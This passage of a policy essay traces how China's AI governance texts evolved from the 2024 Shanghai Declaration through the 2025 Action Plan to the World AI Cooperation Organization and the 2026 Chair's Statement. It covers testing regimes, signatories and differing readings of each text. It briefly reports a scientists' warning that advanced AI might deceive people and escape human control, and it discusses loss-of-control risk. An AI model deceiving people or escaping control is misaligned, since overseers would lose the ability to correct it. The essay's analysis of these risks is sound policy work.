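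CAICT asked for those answers by 15 March 2025. In July it published 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found too generic to show what any one company was doing. By then five more companies had joined, bringing the total to 22. The revised text added a promise to take part in international dialogue and mentioned misuse in high-risk scenarios, but it dropped the references to agents and robots and did not define the frontier risks it referred to.

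AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) is harsher. It reports that DeepSeek was missing from the second round, whereas Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original 17. The published list may combine the signatories of both versions. AI Frontiers also found that no Chinese company had fulfilled the Seoul commitments it had signed, though compliance was uneven worldwide. This doesn't prove that companies broke their domestic commitments, which are separate. Breaches of those would be harder to demonstrate because they have no deadline, whereas the Seoul commitments were due by the Paris summit of February 2025.

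A group of leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the Paris summit and presented it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, Peking University, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, and Singer and colleagues conclude that its main function is to represent China abroad. In 2025 AI Frontiers found that it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own, though an official from China's main economic planning agency confirmed at that year's Shanghai conference that it had government support.

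Both the declaration and CnAISDA's founding document call for cooperation to keep AI out of the hands of terrorist organisations, but only the founding document proposes early-warning thresholds for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Singer and colleagues trace CnAISDA's origins from the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s through China's own AI norms and regulations, the Bletchley summit and the founding of the British and American institutes. They then describe a panel in Beijing in June 2024, where Chinese experts welcomed the idea of a national institute, and the Third Plenum in July. The declaration came out between those two events, but they don't include it in their account of CnAISDA's origins.

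The changes in emergency planning also seem to stem more from the Third Plenum than from the declaration. In February 2025 the government added AI safety to the risks that officials must monitor under the national emergency plan, and Concordia AI traces this change to the plenum. A later revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

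Testing has expanded, and CAICT is central to it. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes a scheme in which companies register their models and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publishes the results. Registration is by invitation, so a company with a dangerous model could presumably decline to take part.

Results so far are mixed on hacking, one of the two dangers that Concordia AI highlighted in the declaration. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In May 2026 Concordia AI found through its own monitoring of frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August its risk indices had risen severalfold.

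China may next make AI testing compulsory. On 29 June 2026 Premier Li chaired a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, that called for better rules on AI testing and certification and for a tiered system. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interprets this as preparation for controls on the release of models. Such controls would go well beyond what the declaration encourages. They would also build on the 2023 Initiative, which had already proposed testing by risk level and tiered management.

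## From the declaration to the 2025 Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China's next major text on AI diplomacy was the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which it released at the United Nations in September 2024. The plan took up the theme of the General Assembly resolution that China had sponsored in July. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a "Group of Friends" of eighty countries and UN entities, co-chaired by China and Zambia, that holds seminars and other events on capacity building.

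The World AI Conference issued its second governance text, the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, on 26 July 2025. Three days earlier, the White House had published its own AI Action Plan, which called for stricter export controls and for countering rivals' influence in international bodies. *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all* (Liang, 2025), a Xinhua column by a Tsinghua University professor, briefly but pointedly contrasts the two plans. The timing helped China's case, but three days is too short to negotiate and translate 13 points, so the Chinese plan was hardly a reply to the American one.

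The day before the 2025 conference opened, Chinese and foreign scientists ended a meeting in Shanghai by issuing a statement called the "Shanghai Consensus". It has no connection with the Shanghai Declaration. The Shanghai Consensus warned that advanced AI systems might deceive people and escape human control, and it asked developers of frontier AI for safety assurances. The plan that the conference issued the next day contains no such request.

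### What the plan kept, added and left out

The table compares the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's text of the declaration with the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Subject | Declaration (2024) | Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | "Main channel", with no specific body | "Main channel", with support for a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI |
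| Testing | Countries to test AI by risk level | A risk testing and evaluation system, and management by tier and category |
| Sharing test work | Exchange of "policies and practices" | Platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments |
| Tracing | Technologies that people can trace | Traceability systems for AI services |
| Data flows | "Free and orderly", according to law | "Lawful, orderly and free", with a possible global platform for sharing data |
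| Technology barriers | Avoid them | Reduce and remove them |
| Emergencies | Nothing | Information sharing and emergency response |
| Safety research | Develop reliable AI | Invest more, and improve interpretability (how well people can explain a model's workings) |
| Open-source AI | Nothing | Technical safety guidelines for open-source communities |
| AI's own energy use | Nothing | Standards for energy and water efficiency |

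The testing clause changed more than the table shows. In 2024 the conference encouraged countries, "in light of their national conditions", to set up testing based on risk levels. In 2025 it wrote that "we need to" build "a risk testing and evaluation system for AI". The new clause no longer mentions countries or their national conditions, and again assigns the task to an unidentified "we". The risk levels now apply to how governments manage AI, an approach the plan only proposes to "explore". The plan does not settle the practical choices that the declaration left to each government.

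Two other points in the plan would put tests to use. One asks for regular safety assessments of AI in public services such as healthcare and transport. The other proposes the mutual recognition platforms, under which a developer that passed an assessment in one country might not have to repeat it in another. But the proposal appears in a list of things that leading AI countries could do for developing ones, next to joint laboratories and training courses. Poorer countries could easily end up accepting results from richer ones without having their own accepted in return.

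The clause on tracing became narrower in the plan, which refers to tracing AI services "to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI technologies". This wording suggests that the clause is aimed more at users than at developers.

The clause on emergencies is awkward in the official English. The newsletter Geopolitechs (2025) translates part of it as "threat information sharing", a term from cybersecurity, where organisations warn one another about attacks. An equivalent for AI would be useful because a laboratory that found a new way around a model's safeguards could alert others before criminals used it. The plan doesn't specify what counts as a threat or whom a laboratory should alert.

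Several things in the declaration have no counterpart in the plan at all:

- terrorists and organised crime
- hacking and malware
- disinformation
- the effect of AI on employment
- public consultation
- human decision-making and supervision
- accountability

The first two are the dangers Concordia AI singled out in its summary of the declaration. The plan refers to misuse only in general terms. It keeps public education in AI but drops the promise to give the public a say in decisions. Its only remaining reference to human supervision is the word "controllability", though this probably wasn't a change of policy, since Premier Li told the same conference that humanity should control AI. Speakers there were also more specific than the plan about extreme risks. The head of CAICT warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

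The English text of the declaration does not use the word "sovereignty", while the plan uses it twice, once among its basic principles. However, the plan leaves out the declaration's request that AI sellers obey the laws of the countries they sell to.

### Did the declaration lead to the plan?

*Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) presents the declaration, the 2025 Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization as successive products of one conference. (The article also mentions the declaration's "signatories", but the declaration has none.) The shared venue and organisers are weak evidence that each product led to the next, because a yearly conference with "global governance" in its name will tend to issue governance texts whether or not the last one mattered.

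Some of the wording is better evidence of a link between the two texts. The declaration calls for high-quality datasets "to better nourish AI development", and the plan calls for them "to provide more nourishment for AI development". The 2023 Initiative has no such clause. Both introductions also argue that the world can realise AI's full potential only by working together. Whoever drafted the plan probably consulted the declaration or drew on the same official phrases.

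Other wording in the 2025 Action Plan goes back to the 2023 Initiative rather than the declaration. Management by tier and category and explicit references to sovereignty appear in both the Initiative and the plan, but not in the declaration. The plan's opening line, which calls AI a new frontier in human development, also closely follows the opening of the Initiative.

Chinese accounts of the plan's origins don't mention the declaration either. The plan cites two UN agreements from September 2024: the Pact for the Future and its annex on digital cooperation, the Global Digital Compact. Liang's account starts with the 11 proposals of the 2023 Initiative and describes a "transition from initiative to action plan". A Fudan University report treats the 2025 Action Plan as the start of the move from principles to practical projects.

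*Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, July 2026) lists the 2023 Initiative, the UN resolution, the September 2024 plan, a later initiative on applying AI across the economy, and the new organisation. It mentions neither the declaration nor the 2025 Action Plan. Because both are missing, the list is weak evidence of which text influenced which, but it suggests that Chinese leaders rank conference documents below those that the state issues in its own name. By contrast, *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026), a foreign critique, includes the 2025 Action Plan among China's initiatives but not the declaration.

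There is decent evidence that the declaration and the 2025 Action Plan came from the same policymaking system, but the evidence that the Action Plan depended on the declaration is weak. Without the declaration, the drafters would still have had the 2023 Initiative, the September 2024 plan and the Global Digital Compact to work from. The declaration also can't be the source of the Action Plan's new safety proposals, because it doesn't contain them.

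### Readings of the plan

Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) was fairly positive about the plan's content. It called the safety proposals detailed and saw strong support for international measures such as joint testing and emergency protocols. It also thought the plan reflected a growing view that safety should be part of capacity building and open-source development. But it had doubts about whether the plan would be carried out, because the plan did not bear the central government's name and no government body had been publicly identified to implement it.

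That criticism has held up reasonably well. The two UN bodies that the plan supported started work, but they came from the Global Digital Compact and a General Assembly resolution, not from Shanghai. A closer match is an initiative that CAICT launched in Geneva in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that it invites organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. This would be a sensible first step towards mutual recognition, though so far it is only an invitation.

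In *Toward a Shared Future*, an article for Kenya's public broadcaster, Biegon (2025) welcomed the plan as a significant milestone with "extensive international participation". This is a sign of interest from a country the plan is meant to help. But countries that took part in the conference did not necessarily agree to the text, and the plan, like the declaration, lists no countries.

Wu (2025), of Fudan University, gives a more mixed assessment in *From innovation to deployment*. Wu argues that China's focus on putting AI to use, rather than on laboratory breakthroughs, could help poorer countries modernise faster. But Wu finds the plan's promises of inclusion "state-centric" and short of "operational substance". For example, the energy proposals come without carbon accounting or independent verification.

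Basu is more hostile and sees the plan and the proposed organisation as part of an effort to rewrite global norms to suit an authoritarian state. In his view, capacity building and diplomacy support each other, because exports of Chinese technology expand China's power and UN language makes its state-centred approach look legitimate. He gives the example of a Chinese language model that censors discussion of the right to protest wherever people use it. The risk is plausible, but the plan doesn't require any country to buy Chinese models, and its support for open-source AI would let buyers modify them.

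Basu also wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions China was proposing. Two months later, many of them did.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li announced the proposed organisation on the day the conference released the plan. Official media listed its goals as cooperation on innovation, inclusive development and coordinated governance. Li had covered the same three themes, in the same order, in his speech to the 2024 conference, where he also called for an international mechanism with universal participation. If anything from that week in July 2024 anticipated the organisation, it was more likely the speech than the declaration.

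At the 2025 conference's ministerial meeting, the successor to the 2024 roundtable, a Chinese vice foreign minister invited other governments to take part in the design. Concordia AI saw no other immediate result from the meeting.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the signatories and notes that the organisation operates outside the UN system. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the ceremony. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister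 Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). By then the organisation had 38 founding members, and China was the first to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

Unlike the declaration, the World AI Cooperation Organization has identified parties, a founding agreement, a headquarters and a ratification process. Its role in safety is much less developed. Xinhua reports that the agreement aims to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", and RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists the promotion of safe and ethical AI among the organization's objectives. Neither Xinhua's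 account nor the 2026 conference's own description, which is mostly about helping the Global South catch up, mentions model testing, incident reporting or limits on dangerous systems.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure this emphasis before the signing. They scored 15 instruments and institutions from 0 to 1 on several principles. For each instrument or institution, they added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted those for rights and safety. The result was +2.0 for the proposed organisation, +1.5 for the 2023 Initiative and −1.0 for the Bletchley summit. The 15 did not include the Shanghai Declaration. The researchers treat the Initiative as the organisation's precursor.

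The index needs careful interpretation because it has three positive terms and two negative ones. A body that fully embraced all five principles would score +1, not zero, and one with full marks for safety could still score +2 if it scored zero for rights. The study's other measure, which is easier to interpret, gave one point each for a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership. The proposed organisation scored one out of five. The July signing has since improved on that, at least formally.

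Observers disagree about whether the organisation competes with the UN. All UN members had met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and one reading is that Beijing wants to set standards before that process produces anything binding. Another is that the organisation doesn't compete with the UN, because its programme of training and access to computing power closely matches what Guterres proposed in Geneva. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin thinks the first reading is right about intent and the second about substance. China isn't alone in focusing on capacity building. In consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked it first, while most other groups put safety first.

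The members don't form a unified bloc either. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI and chip supply chains, only weeks before it signed in Shanghai. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes the organisation as Xi's bet that countries priced out of American models will find a Shanghai-based alternative attractive. She calls the offer more attractive than most, but wants to see a broader range of members before she believes it is gaining support. The nine additional signatures are a start, although no major Western democracy was among the original 29.

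### The 2026 conference and loss of control

The 2026 conference had more political weight than earlier ones. Xi spoke, as did the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand. The official report on the 2024 conference named no foreign heads of government.

This time the conference issued a Chair's Statement instead of a declaration or a plan. In diplomacy, a chair's statement is usually the host's summary of a meeting, which participants don't have to vote on or sign. The label is more accurate than "declaration" was, although the text still sometimes uses "we should".

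Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives the full text. The statement restores references to terrorism, employment and human control, which were absent in 2025. It says that AI should always remain under human control, whereas in 2024 the conference had asked only for human supervision of AI tools used against AI risks. It also says that leading AI companies should develop their models "with prudence", fit them with guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. Neither earlier text made similar requests of frontier AI developers. The statement also asks for clear limits on what AI agents may decide. It still does not mention disinformation or public consultation.

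The change fits what people were discussing that week. Concordia AI head Brian Tse told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, that he had seen more discussion in China of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, especially the risks from frontier models. New capabilities explain this shift much better than the two-year-old declaration does.

Xi said in his speech that as AI advances, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (*shikong*), a phrase missing from all three conference texts. The official summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), omits this clause, which comes near the end of the speech, but keeps his broader call for human control. Still, a public speech by Xi carries far more authority in China than anything the conference publishes.

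How much officials will do about it is uncertain. Paul Triolo, who attended the conference, calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and reports a leading safety researcher's quip that they "could have been written by me". Graylin, in the same collection, heard from people close to the regulators that regulators still mainly understand safety as control of information, and that companies treat it as a matter of compliance. Loss of control was largely absent from laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutes were paying more attention to it. Rebecca Arcesati, writing for DigiChina, isn't convinced that the leadership has in mind what foreign researchers call alignment risk. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before had given human control a broader meaning that included preserving human judgement. These accounts can all be true, because regulators have kept their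 old habits even though Xi's wording is new.

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and other departments issued an action plan on the day of the speech. Because named government bodies issued the plan, it avoids part of Concordia AI's objection to the 2025 text. But safety is a small part of the plan. China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes measures in eight areas, including data, computing power, open-source development and training. Tanner and colleagues list security governance as one of the eight.

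Xi made similar pledges. Over five years, China is to offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, set up cooperation centres with six regional groupings and bring an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. Outsiders can check these promises, unlike the declaration's, but none concerns the safety of AI models.

China and the United States discuss AI separately, in bilateral talks. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that the two countries agreed to a dialogue on AI after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Xiaomeng Lu wrote for DigiChina that the dialogue was still taking shape in July. Triolo expected the two governments to discuss guardrails for frontier models for the first time in September.
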